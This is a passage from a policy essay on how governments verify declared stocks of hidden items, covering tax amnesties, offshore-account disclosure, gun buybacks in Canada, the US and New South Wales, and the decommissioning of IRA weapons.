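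The experimental evidence suggests the warning is right. Torgler and Schaltegger report that average compliance fell after an amnesty in a 1990 experiment by Alm, McKee and Beck. The fall came from participants who had been moderately compliant, while those who had been highly compliant stayed that way. Participants who had been offered an amnesty were also more likely to expect another, even though they had been told there would not be one. However, *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) reports that an amnesty followed by stricter enforcement produced higher compliance than stricter enforcement alone.

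Evidence from an actual amnesty is less worrying. In *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, Alm and Beck (1993) studied Colorado's tax collections from 1980 to 1989 and found that the state's 1985 amnesty had practically no lasting effect on their level or trend. Colorado also stepped up enforcement after the amnesty, which may have offset harm from the amnesty itself. The result still suggests that one amnesty backed by tougher enforcement does little harm, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a fourth or fifth amnesty.

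How a government decides on an amnesty may matter too. Torgler and Schaltegger ran an experiment with 122 people in Switzerland and Costa Rica, who received the same income in each of 25 rounds and chose how much to declare. Participants generally voted against having an amnesty, and compliance rose after the vote only if they had been able to discuss it first.

### Offshore accounts and leaked data

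As with unrecorded guns, the authorities don't know how many hidden bank accounts there are or who has them. In March 2009 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), invited people to declare theirs. They had to pay the tax they owed, plus penalties of 20% of that tax and at least 20% of the money in the account. Despite the penalties, about 15,000 people came forward in seven months. A second round in 2011 drew about 18,000, and in 2012 the IRS made the offer open-ended. Taxconnections, a tax website, reports that in March 2018 the IRS announced it would close the programme that September.

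In a press release cited by the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), the IRS said its offshore programmes had recovered $8 billion by October 2015. Langenmayr quotes an estimate that the US loses about $70 billion a year to offshore evasion by individuals. The programmes had therefore recovered little more than a tenth of one year's losses, although the estimate of those losses is no more reliable than the estimates of banned guns.

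Langenmayr tested whether the 2009 programme also encouraged evasion. She compared US deposits in offshore banking centres with a mix of other countries' deposits, weighted to resemble the US before the programme began, and concluded that evasion increased. Deposits are an indirect measure, because people can hold money offshore legally and an owner who has declared an account can leave the money there. Her model also predicts an increase in evasion, which gives the finding some support.

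She nevertheless thinks governments should offer such programmes, because a taxpayer can assemble the evidence with far less effort than an inspector. In her survey of German tax offices, which produced 18 responses, a case took about six and a half working days on average after a voluntary disclosure, and she estimates that it would have taken 56 days without one. The taxpayer does much of the work of establishing completeness, because German law requires people to disclose everything and to prove that they have. A disclosure can therefore run to hundreds of pages.

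The German evidence also shows what can happen when p suddenly rises. From February 2010, German authorities bought data on secret accounts from former employees of foreign banks. The press covered the purchases widely, and voluntary disclosures increased. Customers could not know whose names were in the data, so one purchase could raise the risk for every German with a hidden account at that bank. This gives purchased data a big advantage over a police file, because an owner who was never asked to register a gun can be fairly sure of not being listed.

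But raising p in one place may just move the stock elsewhere. When tax havens agreed to share information, according to research that Langenmayr cites, evaders tended to shift their money to another haven rather than bring it home. The people with the most to hide may also fear that the authorities will later use a confession against them. Italy's 1982 amnesty dealt with that fear by keeping the tax authority from learning how much income people had hidden. A verifier that copied this would collect more items but learn much less about the stock.

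The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has defended narrow programmes that waive penalties for people who come forward before the authorities detect them. Participants still pay the tax with interest, so such a programme is less likely than a broad amnesty to seem unfair. The World Economic Forum article adds that a government expecting p to rise further should consider charging more for late confessions, which gives holders a reason not to wait.

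### Immunity for the first to confess

Holders who hide something together also risk one of them giving the others away. Competition authorities use this risk against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. In the United States and the European Union, the first member to confess can get full immunity, while the others face large fines.

The same model can be applied to two people who together hide a store of weapons. Each values the store at 1,500, confessing costs 100, the penalty is 20,000, and there is no payment. Each will confess if the total risk of discovery is at least 8%. If the police have only a 3% chance of finding the store themselves, both stay silent. But if one of them thinks there is a 5.2% chance that the other will confess, the total risk reaches 8% and confessing first becomes the safer choice. Each also knows that the other can make the same calculation,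 so a small doubt can grow. An amnesty that covers everyone until the deadline removes this pressure, because nobody loses by confessing second.

Nobody knows how many cartels remain secret, so it is hard to establish how well leniency works against them. If confessions rise after a leniency programme begins, more cartels may be breaking up, or there may have been more cartels to begin with. If confessions later fall, the programme may have deterred new cartels or led members to trust each other more.

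The method should transfer best to small groups whose members each know where the weapons are, can prove it, and believe that the state will punish whoever confesses second. It does nothing about a lone owner whose gun nobody else knows about. It is also much weaker where members can take revenge. A member who would pay 5,000 to avoid reprisals for confessing will stay silent unless they think there is at least about a 31% chance that the other will confess. Immunity would then need to come with protection, and perhaps a new home.

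A violent organisation can also respond by telling fewer people where its weapons are. This may make the weapons harder for the group to use, but it leaves the verifier with fewer potential witnesses. A member who reveals one store may know nothing about the others, so a confession can prove that the group's declaration was incomplete while the verifier still doesn't know what else is missing.

### City buybacks with no questions asked

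Many US cities have tried a much gentler approach, letting anyone sell a gun to the police for cash or a gift card without explaining where it came from. Baltimore started in 1974, paying $50 each for about 13,500 guns. A federal agency refused to fund more purchases, arguing that if shops sell guns for less than $50, people will buy them to resell to the police. A buyback is less prone to this problem when the law also bans new sales.

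Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), in *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, identified 339 such buybacks between 1991 and 2015. For their main analysis, they used monthly crime reports from 245 police agencies, each covering at least 50,000 people. They compared changes in gun crime around 94 buybacks in 43 cities with changes over the same months elsewhere, adjusting for differences such as income, policing and gun laws.

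The paper found no sign that buybacks reduced gun crime. With 95% confidence, it rules out a fall of more than about 1% in the following year (it gives 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3% in different places). Death records also showed no fall in gun homicides or suicides. Gun crime seemed to rise by about 7% in the first two months, and the paper suggests that criminals may have expected less resistance from disarmed victims. The evidence for that idea is weak, because a stricter statistical test found about a 15% chance of seeing such a rise even if buybacks had no effect.

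Most participants were not the people cities were worried about. In one study the researchers cite, 81% of participants were white, 59% were over 55, and most lived outside the city. More than half of sellers in such studies had another gun at home. In another study, about a quarter of participants said the gun they sold didn't work properly. This fits the model, because a lawful owner faces no penalty for keeping a gun, so pF is zero and only people who value their gun at less than the payment will sell. Cities typically paid between $25 and $450, when even a used gun could cost more than $500.

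The finding about crime is less informative than it looks because the buybacks were tiny. The median one collected 157 guns, or 4 for every 10,000 residents of the county. The United States has about 1.2 guns per person, so the median buyback collected roughly 0.03% of the local stock. Even if gun crime fell in proportion to the number of guns, the fall would be far too small for the study to detect. Ferrazares and colleagues found no evidence that larger buybacks worked better, but the average buyback collected only 14 guns per 10,000 residents, so most of the larger ones were still small.

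Supporters of buybacks can point to Boston, which in 2006 paid $200 per gun, required proof of residence and placed its collection points in high-crime areas. It took in 1,019 guns, all handguns, and shootings fell by 30% over the next four years. The buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence, so its contribution to the fall is unknown. But it suggests that location and price can change which guns people hand in.

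Australia's compulsory buyback of 1996–97 collected more than 640,000 guns. Ferrazares and colleagues cite an estimate that this was 20% of all privately owned guns, legal ones included. Like the American cities, Australia paid for the guns, but it had also made keeping them a crime.

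## Deadlines and prosecution in gun bans

When an amnesty ends, anyone who still has a banned gun can be prosecuted without having done anything new. But a court can punish the owner only if someone finds the gun, and some governments have announced severe penalties with no clear plan for finding owners.

### How police find an owner after the deadline

With a register, police can compare the list of owners with the list of surrendered guns and write to every owner whose gun isn't on the second list. This takes little work per owner, although the state has to pay for the register years in advance and keep it accurate. Dealers' sales records take more work, because officers have to collect them shop by shop, and they usually name the first buyer rather than the present owner. Tips from relatives or neighbours take little effort to receive, but police have to rule out a grudge and usually need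 enough evidence for a warrant. Officers also find guns while searching for something else, which takes almost no extra work but doesn't happen often.

New Zealand seized an average of 42 guns of the banned types a year from 2020 to 2023, which gives a rough idea of how rarely police find a hidden gun. If owners were hiding 5,000 such guns, each gun had about a 0.8% chance of being found in a year, or roughly 8% over ten years. If they were hiding 100,000, the chance was about 0.04% a year, or roughly 0.4% over ten years. The imaginary owner in the decision model gave up a gun at 3%, which is between the two ten-year figures. A farmer who never attracts police attention faces a much lower risk than average.

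Finding a banned gun doesn't guarantee a conviction either. The prosecution has to prove that the gun is banned and that the accused knowingly had it, which takes officers' and lawyers' time. Police who find an old rifle in the safe of someone with no criminal record may prefer to confiscate it without pursuing charges.

### Canada's long amnesty

In May 2020, Canada's government banned more than 1,500 makes and models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15 rifle. Further orders in December 2024 and March 2025 raised the number to more than 2,500. The amnesty for owners was due to end on 30 April 2022 but is still in force more than six years after the first ban.

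Canada's government opened a compensation programme to businesses in November 2024 and to individuals in January 2026. Individuals who declared their guns by 31 March could then be paid to hand them in or have them permanently deactivated. Anyone who missed that date still has to deactivate the gun at their own expense, export it or give it to the police without payment before the amnesty ends, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). After that, the maximum penalty is ten years in prison, according to Mauser's opinion piece against the ban, *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians*. Owners could also lose their gun licences.

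By 9 June, individuals had declared 68,793 guns. Press reports often compared this with the 136,000 guns for which the government had set aside money. *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (Bronskill, 2026) correctly describes the 136,000 as a budget figure, since nobody had counted that many guns in private hands.

A lower figure appeared in October, when Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) reported that owners had surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns to police. The 41% comes from an answer the government gave in Parliament. According to Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*, the government estimated that individuals had held 166,555 affected guns. Owners had declared 68,793 of them, or 41%, but many of the declared guns were still in their owners' homes. The surrender rate must therefore be lower than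 41% unless people handed in guns outside the programme.

The denominator is uncertain too:

| Estimate of guns held by individuals | Stock | Share declared |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier government range, low end | 125,000 | 55% |
| Government's latest estimate | 166,555 | 41% |
| Earlier government range, high end | 175,000 | 39% |
| Upper figure cited by Mauser | 500,000 | 14% |

The firearms industry estimated that the 2020 ban covered 518,000 guns, while the government put the number at about 150,000. Global News attributed the difference to the unknown number of unregistered guns. The industry had an interest in a high figure because it made the buyback look expensive and impractical.

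### The businesses' guns

The claims from businesses are a stronger reason to doubt the government's estimates than the industry's criticism. In March 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that businesses had claimed compensation for 7,299 guns, more than 80% of the number it estimated they held, which implies an estimate of no more than about 9,100. By the end of April, businesses had claimed compensation for 12,195, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*.

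The programme then reopened to cover all the banned models, and claims from businesses reached 74,073 by June 2026. The government had estimated the whole stock, including the later bans, at about 180,000 guns. Subtracting its estimate of 166,555 held by individuals leaves about 13,400 for businesses, so businesses claimed more than five times as many guns as the estimates implied. Officials still have to validate some of the claims, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Businesses keep stock records and pay tax on their sales, so their guns should have been easier to estimate than private ones. If the government was this far off for businesses, its estimate for individuals deserves little confidence.

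The error could also make the programme look better than it was. Adding the businesses' claims to the individuals' declarations gives about 142,900 guns, or 79% of the estimated total of 180,000. Both this figure and the 41% divide real counts by official estimates, but the 79% is more misleading because its count includes the businesses' unexpected guns, which were mostly missing from the estimate.

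### Collection without the police

Many police forces refused to collect the guns for the federal government. CP24 (2026) reported in January that Toronto's police would not help and that the Ontario Provincial Police, which covers about a quarter of the province, had also declined. The Ottawa Police Service and its board decided that becoming a collection site would put undue strain on core policing (*Ottawa Police not participating in federal Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*, Ottawa Police Service, 2026). The Halton Regional Police Service also declined, but told residents they could still surrender banned guns through its existing weapons amnesty, which any owner could use without declaring anything to the federal government.

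Provincial politicians also objected. *More than half of provinces and territories reject role* (Taylor, 2026) listed Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan, Alberta and Newfoundland and Labrador among those that had refused by late January, when only Quebec had signed an agreement to help. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that kept the programme out. According to the gun-control group PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), this left about 8,600 guns there uncollected, although their owners had declared them by the deadline as the government asked.

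Elsewhere, the government relied heavily on mobile collection units. Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* describes a parliamentary answer of 18 November that names five partners, including Quebec and the Winnipeg police. Together they had agreed to take at most 12,836 guns, about a fifth of those declared outside Alberta and Saskatchewan. Gunn Reid writes for Rebel News, an outlet hostile to the programme, but these figures come from the government's answer.

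In the same answer, the government refused to give the number of guns collected, saying that the department would report results when the programme ended. The government had expected to finish by October. PolySeSouvient, which supports the ban, says the programme ended that month and that the final number recovered is unknown.

Payments allow a rough guess at how many guns the government bought from individuals. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports an entry in federal spending records, dated the end of September, for C$58.4 million paid to individuals. In the first business phase, the government paid about C$1,800 per gun. At that price, C$58.4 million would cover some 32,000 guns, a little under half of the guns individuals had declared. Mauser calculates an average of about C$1,300 across all business claims, which would imply 45,000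 guns. His average may be too low, because it divides the money paid by every gun claimed, including any not yet paid for. Individuals may also have handed in cheaper guns than shops did, and payments lag behind collections. Still, the estimates suggest that by the end of September the government had paid for between a fifth and a quarter of the guns it thought individuals held.

The programme's budget is C$742.5 million, of which up to C$248.6 million is for compensation. If the government spent the rest on running the programme, that would come to about C$3,500 for each gun declared or claimed, nearly twice what it paid for a typical gun in the first phase.

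### Waiting for the court

In March 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The amnesty was due to end on 30 October, but in June the government's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (Canada Gazette, 2026) extended it to the 90th day after the last of four related appeals ends. The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November and will probably rule in 2027.

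The extension is fair to owners, since prosecuting people under an order the court might strike down would be hard to defend. But the government did not reopen the compensation programme. Owners therefore had to decide whether to take the money before they knew whether the ban would survive, though they could be punished only after the court ruled.

Even an owner who was certain to be caught might sensibly have waited for the court's ruling. With the numbers used earlier, surrendering for payment leaves the owner 900 better off. If the owner waits and the court strikes down the ban, they keep a gun worth 1,500 to them. If the court upholds it, they can still hand in the gun without payment, losing 100 in time and travel. Waiting is better on average if they think the ban has less than a 37.5% chance of surviving. At exactly 37.5%, waiting is also worth 900 (0.625 × 1,500 − 0.375 × 100). An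 owner who expects to stay hidden has even more reason to wait.

Canada's results are therefore weak evidence about what owners do when they face prosecution, because no owner has yet faced it under this ban. Owners may also have learned from the repeated extensions not to take the next deadline seriously, as taxpayers did from repeated tax amnesties.

It is also unclear who would look for the remaining guns. Global News reported that the police chief in Peterborough, Ontario, said his force would not send officers to find them, but stressed that compliance with the law was not voluntary. Global News' *Ottawa’s gun buyback pilot was ‘successful,’ destroyed 25 guns* describes a leaked recording in which a gun owner told the public safety minister, who was his landlord, that he would refuse to hand in his guns and worried that police would arrest him. The minister told him not to ask for an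 explanation of the programme's logic, and later called his own comments misguided.

The declarations could have given police a list of owners, but officials told Parliament that the system was "not a registry" and that they would eventually destroy the data, according to Gunn Reid's *Roughly 38,000 gun owners sign up for Liberal confiscation program*. That promise probably encouraged some people to declare. It also means that after the amnesty, police may have difficulty tracing someone who declared a gun and then changed their mind, unless they check before the data is destroyed.

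### A register in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales started with much better records, because its register lists individual guns. After two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the state passed a law limiting how many guns each person may own. Recreational hunters may have four, while farmers and sport shooters may have ten. One of the gunmen had legally owned six guns, so the state already knew where they were, but this did not prevent the attack. A cap of four would have left him with fewer guns.

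The register lets the state estimate how many guns are over the limit by counting each owner's guns and subtracting the number allowed. According to Orange City Life, the state estimates that the 18% of licence holders who would be eligible for the buyback have up to 274,000 surplus guns. About one person in 33 has a licence in a state of roughly 8.5 million people, so that 18% comes to some 46,000 owners, with an average of up to about six surplus guns each. Canada's government could not have made this calculation, because many of the guns it banned were unregistered.

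The buyback opened on 2 November 2026. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. Together these are 4% of the 274,000. The low figure reflects capacity more than owners' willingness, since only six police stations were accepting guns and, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, a summary of an Australian news report, owners had booked every available appointment. Another 34 stations were due to start accepting guns in December.

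Owners also have reasons to wait. The caps already apply to people buying guns, but according to UA.News the state had not yet required existing owners to surrender their surplus guns, because it was still settling the exemptions. The opposition has promised to abolish the caps for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the next election. The maximum payment is currently A$1,000, but a second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns, so the owner of an expensive rifle would lose money by surrendering it now. Until owners are required to surrender guns, the 4% measures interest in a voluntary offer.

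Even with a register, the number of guns that owners should surrender isn't fixed. Some farmers with several properties and some elite sport shooters may be allowed to keep more than ten, and each exemption would reduce the 274,000. An owner over the limit might also sell a gun to someone under it. The register should record that sale, so the state could count it as compliance even though the number of guns in circulation stayed the same.

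Once the duty applies, the register should make it much easier to enforce. Police will be able to list everyone who still has too many guns without searching any houses, and a registered owner who claims to have lost a gun will have to explain the loss. The register can't help with guns that were never entered in it, and it may contain errors, as New Zealand's file did. The state gave its registry A$43 million to close gaps in its intelligence, so it evidently didn't think the existing records were good enough.

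### When the state has few records

A surrender total can reveal little about compliance when owners have other ways to comply, as a 2019 ban in the United States shows. The ban covered bump stocks, attachments that use a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The government reclassified them as machine guns, and owners had to destroy them or hand them in by March, without compensation, or risk a federal felony charge. The devices had never been registered, and owners who cut them up at home did not have to tell anyone. A small number of surrenders would therefore be consistent with either widespread obedience or widespread defiance. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had exceeded its powers. The ruling freed owners who had hidden their bump stocks from the federal ban, but those who had obeyed had already lost theirs. Canadian owners waiting for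 a ruling from their own court presumably know about this outcome.

A 2023 Illinois law asked less of gun owners. It banned the sale of many semi-automatic guns but let people keep the ones they already had if they reported them to the state police by the start of 2024. Owners gave up only privacy, so this was a restriction rather than a surrender, and the number of registrations measures their willingness to be on a list. The state knows how many people have a gun licence, but dividing registrations by licences would understate compliance, since many licence holders own only hunting guns or pistols that the law doesn't cover. Calculating the compliance rate requires the number of people who own a covered gun, which the state passed the law partly to find out.

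Serbia's amnesty followed two mass shootings within two days in May 2023. People could hand in illegal weapons without explaining where they got them, and the government promised harsher punishment for those who kept them. Such an amnesty covers military weapons left over from the wars of the 1990s as well as guns bought illegally more recently. A large number of surrendered weapons could mean that people feared the new penalties. It could equally mean that many families had been waiting for a safe way to get rid of an unwanted rifle, or that the shootings had changed how people felt about having guns at home.

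Prosecutions would be better evidence of enforcement than surrender totals, but police often find a banned item while investigating another crime, so the people they charge are mostly those already suspected of something else. A hundred such cases would barely change the risk for an owner whom police have no other reason to search.

### When declaring an item means confessing to a crime

If a gun ban requires owners to declare their weapons, someone who bought a rifle legally before the ban can report it without admitting an offence, but someone who already held one illegally would be giving the police the evidence needed to convict them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to do this.

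In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the government had charged a man with possessing a short-barrelled shotgun that he had not registered as federal law required. The law covered a narrow class of weapons associated with crime, and most of the people who still had to register had obtained one illegally, so registering would have alerted the authorities to that offence. The US Supreme Court ruled that properly claiming the constitutional protection against self-incrimination was a complete defence to charges of either failing to register such a weapon or possessing an unregistered one.

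The decision gave the best excuse for not registering to the holders the state most wanted to find, because registering would have incriminated them. The state could still punish lawful owners who failed to register, since they faced no such risk.

Congress responded the same year by barring prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences by the person who supplied it. It also provided a short amnesty. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the revised law. A government can therefore compel a declaration if it gives up the right to use that declaration as evidence.

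This protection is narrower than a general amnesty. Suppose someone declares an illegal gun and police later connect it to a robbery through a witness who knew nothing of the declaration. Prosecutors could still bring the robbery case, but they might have to show that the declaration had not led police to the witness. Keeping declarations away from investigators makes this easier to prove, but also stops police from using them to find other hidden guns.

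Full immunity encourages more people to come forward, but it forgives more serious crimes. A government may reasonably accept that for an item that could do great harm. For ordinary guns, it seems better to protect the declaration itself but leave other crimes open to prosecution.

In US law the protection against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company cannot refuse to produce its records on this ground. Its managers can still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally. A regulator that needs employees to explain the records may therefore have to offer some of them immunity.

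### What the evidence can say about deterrence

A harsher announced penalty can accompany a lower chance of being caught. Canada has a maximum sentence of ten years, but several police forces have said they won't help with the programme, and the government plans to destroy its list of declarations. New South Wales doesn't yet impose a duty on existing owners, but once it does, nearly every registered owner over the limit can expect the police to know they are over it. Raising Canada's maximum sentence to fifteen years would probably increase compliance less than sending officers to a few hundred addresses, because owners who don't expect a visit have little reason to care how long the sentence is.

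New Zealand offers the best support for this view within a single ban, because recorded and unrecorded owners faced the same law and deadline. But the two groups differed in other ways, and the surrender rate among unrecorded owners is almost unknown.

Comparisons between countries are weaker still, because the programmes differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of threatening prison. Canada paid owners, the US bump-stock ban offered no compensation, and Illinois let people keep their guns. Serbia acted within days of two massacres, while individual owners in Canada waited nearly six years for a programme to open. A court challenge also gave Canadian owners a reason to delay that was unrelated to the police. Governments even measure outcomes differently, with one counting declarations, another registrations and a third the weapons collected.

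New South Wales could test whether warning letters lead owners to surrender more guns. Once existing owners have a duty to surrender, its registry could send the same letter to everyone over the limit, choosing at random who receives it in the first month and who receives it in the third. If the first group surrendered more guns before the others received their letters, the letter would probably be the reason. The state could also tell a random half of the recipients that an officer would visit after the deadline, then compare the two halves. That would measure how much a credible risk of discovery affects registered owners, but unregistered owners would receive no letter and might react quite differently.

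## Disarming armed groups through agreed numbers and trusted witnesses

A warning letter is unlikely to work on an armed group that can still fight, so negotiators have to persuade it to disarm, usually without knowing how many weapons it has.

### Why a group resists a full declaration

A complete list of weapons shows the government how strong an armed group is. If the total is small, the government may decide it can win the war after all. A list that inspectors can check also has to include the weapons' locations, so a group that provides one before a settlement is secure could lose all its weapons in a raid.

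Members can also go to prison because of the list. Possessing the weapons is usually a crime, and a rifle may carry fingerprints or match bullets from an unsolved murder. A promise not to use the declaration as evidence, like the one the US Congress made to gun owners in 1968, does not cover forensic evidence from the gun itself.

Many groups also refuse to do anything that looks like defeat. *IDDRS 4.10 Disarmament* (2022), the United Nations' standard for its own disarmament staff, warns that even the word "disarmament" can suggest surrender. It offers alternatives such as "laying down arms" and "putting weapons beyond use".

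### From agreement to certificate

Ideally, negotiators settle the main terms in the peace agreement, including who will receive the weapons. If a group won't hand them to the state, a neutral third party may have to take them. The UN standard requires disarmament to be voluntary, with firm guarantees of security and immunity from prosecution for illegally possessing the weapons handed in.

Planners then estimate what weapons the group has. They can use seizures, records of looted armouries, interviews, photographs on social media and any declaration of forces the group made for a ceasefire. As in New Zealand, seizures are a weak guide, because they show only what soldiers happened to find. A full weapons survey can take more than a year.

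At the collection point, fighters come forward one at a time. A commander identifies each fighter, who then unloads the weapon under supervision and hands it over. This takes 15 to 20 minutes per person. At 20 minutes each, a team working eight hours a day would need 84 days to process 2,000 fighters. The UN tells planners to expect a rush near the end, partly because groups hold back some fighters and weapons as protection until they see how the process is going. A low count halfway through is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

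Staff record each weapon's make, model, calibre, serial number and condition, give the fighter a receipt and tag the weapon. Staff should count stored weapons and check at least a tenth of the serial numbers every week, and check all the serial numbers twice a year. The UN prefers to destroy the weapons as soon as possible, usually by cutting, with a third party watching. A procedure from the United Nations (2026) covers each step from receipt to disposal and includes a standard destruction certificate.

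Even done properly, this provides almost no evidence about a rifle that a fighter left at home.

### Weapons per fighter

When nobody knows how many weapons a group has, negotiators can instead require a set number per fighter. If the group has F fighters and each must hand in r weapons, the group owes rF weapons. If it has S weapons, it can meet this requirement and keep S − rF.

Suppose a group has 2,000 fighters, 2,500 working rifles and 1,000 old or broken ones, and gives up as little as the rules allow. The numbers are invented.

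| Rule | Working rifles handed in | Old or broken rifles handed in | Working rifles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rifle per fighter, any condition | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| One working rifle per fighter | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 1.25 working rifles per fighter | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The group complies fully in every row, yet under the loosest rule it keeps 60% of its working rifles. Requiring working rifles helps a great deal, but only negotiators who already had a good estimate of the stock would know to ask for 1.25 per fighter.

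According to the UN standard, past programmes often set weapons criteria that were inconsistent or too lax, so staff collected poor-quality weapons while working ones stayed in circulation. The standard recommends specifying which weapons count as serviceable, and possibly testing whether people who claim to be fighters can handle a weapon.

The number of fighters is uncertain too. Groups exaggerate their membership to gain political weight, and may recruit civilians at the last minute to make up the difference. If the group in the example gave 500 of its old rifles to 500 new recruits, it would still meet a ratio of one weapon per fighter, and the recruits would qualify for benefits meant for fighters. Commanders have also taken weapons from women who were entitled to join a programme and given them to men who wanted to get in.

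A ratio based on individuals can also miss mortars and heavy machine guns, which belong to the group rather than to any one fighter. Negotiators can set a separate ratio based on the crew each weapon needs, or require the group to empty its stores.

Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* reports that an estimated 1,300 combatants in Côte d'Ivoire handed in 828 weapons between June and December 2011, or about 0.64 each. It is hard to tell from this ratio afterwards whether about a third of them never had a gun of their own or left one at home.

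### Northern Ireland's secret inventory

The Provisional IRA, the largest republican armed group in Northern Ireland, fought for decades to end British rule there. Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, had good reason to want it disarmed before they negotiated with its political allies. But in 1996, an international panel chaired by the former US senator George Mitchell concluded that the paramilitary groups would not give up any arms before all-party negotiations (PA-X, *Mitchell Report*).

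The British and Irish governments created a separate body, the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, to deal with the weapons. Its *Initial Report* gives 24 September 1997 as the date it was established. By 2005 its members were John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, and Andrew Sens, an American diplomat. Laws in both countries protected people who handed over arms through the scheme from prosecution for possessing them. The laws also kept the weapons from being used as evidence in court and restricted forensic testing, and the commissioners could not write down serial numbers.

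The IRA's representative began meeting the commission in 1999, and the IRA put some weapons beyond use between 2001 and 2003. On 28 July 2005 it announced the end of its armed campaign and ordered its units to dump their arms. Most of the remaining work took place in one week that September. De Chastelain and Nieminen handled every weapon, identifying, counting and weighing as they went, and often worked from six in the morning until late at night.

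Father Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, and the Reverend Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, watched with them. The Independent reported that the two clergymen and de Chastelain spent "many days, long days" as witnesses. De Chastelain acknowledged that victims of paramilitary violence might wonder why they should believe "these three foreigners". Because the clergymen were local and had no part in the commission's work, their presence made it much harder to claim that nothing had happened.

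But the clergymen could vouch only for the weapons they saw. To judge whether the IRA had brought everything, the commissioners compared their inventory with estimates from the British and Irish security forces. According to The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the two countries' estimates agreed with each other and the inventory was consistent with them.

Consistency with the estimates is a weak test because they were broad ranges. If the range for rifles were 600 to 1,000, a count of 700 would fit it even if 300 rifles were missing. Nobody outside the process knows where the real counts fell within the ranges, because both the ranges and the inventory are secret.

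CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) records other reasons de Chastelain gave when the result was announced. The IRA had told him, when he asked, that this was everything, which it had not done in 2003. He had heard second-hand from the security forces that IRA members were scouring the country for weapons. Most of the ammunition was still in sealed boxes, but a lot of it was loose and in many different sizes, as if people had gathered it from individuals and small hiding places over a long time.

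The loose ammunition is probably the best of this evidence. A group making a token gesture could have handed over a few large stores and would have had less reason to collect odd rounds from all over the country. The loose rounds suggest that the IRA searched widely, though not that every unit gave up all it found.

### The argument over secrecy

Many unionists were not persuaded. The commission published no inventory or photographs and would not say how the weapons had been put beyond use. The ban on recording serial numbers also made it harder to tell whether the weapons included particular shipments. When a journalist asked about guns smuggled from Florida in 1999, Nieminen replied that nobody could tell the date of manufacture just by looking at a modern pistol.

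De Chastelain agreed that openness would have made the commission more credible, and said he had urged it on the IRA for years. The IRA refused, and he thought there would have been no decommissioning without confidentiality. Nieminen said that people could rely on the word of the IRA, the commission and the two witnesses, but that at some point they had to trust someone. The two prime ministers accepted the commission's assessment the same day in their *Joint Statement* (Ahern and Blair, 2005).

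This is a good defence of the secrecy in 2005, since unionists had more to gain from destroyed weapons than from a published list of weapons that still existed. It doesn't fully answer the later complaint that the inventories were withheld. De Chastelain had told reporters that the governments would receive them once every paramilitary group had finished decommissioning, and that the public would eventually see them. In 2011 the commission gave the governments no inventory and sent its records to the US State Department for safekeeping. *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011), from the partisan Republican News, reported unionist anger at the decision.

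In *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, Owen Paterson, then Northern Ireland Secretary, quoted the commission's fear that publishing details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and discourage them from handing over any weapons that turned up later. Those risks may have been real, but the commission could perhaps have said whether its counts fell near the top or the bottom of the estimates without publishing the counts or the estimates. Unionists would have learned much more from that about how complete the disarmament was than from the word "consistent".

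### Reports of weapons the IRA kept

Within four months, the commission had to reconsider its finding. Security sources in Northern Ireland told it that some IRA members and groups had kept a range of arms, including handguns. The sources did not suggest that the quantities were large or that the leadership had approved.

According to The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commissioners responded by consulting the Irish police, whose reliable sources had reported no retained weapons, and by going back to the IRA's representative. The representative said the leadership had questioned each commander and that all had confirmed giving up everything under their control. The commission kept to its original conclusion but added that the IRA could never guarantee that a few weapons had not gone astray, because some of the people who hid them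 had died.

The Independent Monitoring Commission (2006), a separate body that reported on paramilitary activity, was less reassured. It had received reports of several kinds of weapons and ammunition, beyond what the IRA might have lost or its members might have kept for personal protection. It could not tell from the reports how much there was.

In April the monitors concluded that some units had kept weapons against the leadership's wishes. But Magill's *IMC report* also quotes their view that the IRA could no longer return to a military campaign without a significant period of preparation. If they were right, the disarmament had largely achieved its purpose even though the declaration was incomplete, because handguns in a few houses can kill people but can't sustain a war.

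### A fixed number in Aceh and a register in Colombia

Indonesia's government and the Free Aceh Movement, which had fought for Aceh's independence, agreed in their August 2005 peace agreement how many weapons the movement would surrender. Monitors from the European Union and Southeast Asian countries received the weapons in stages while Indonesia withdrew soldiers and police.

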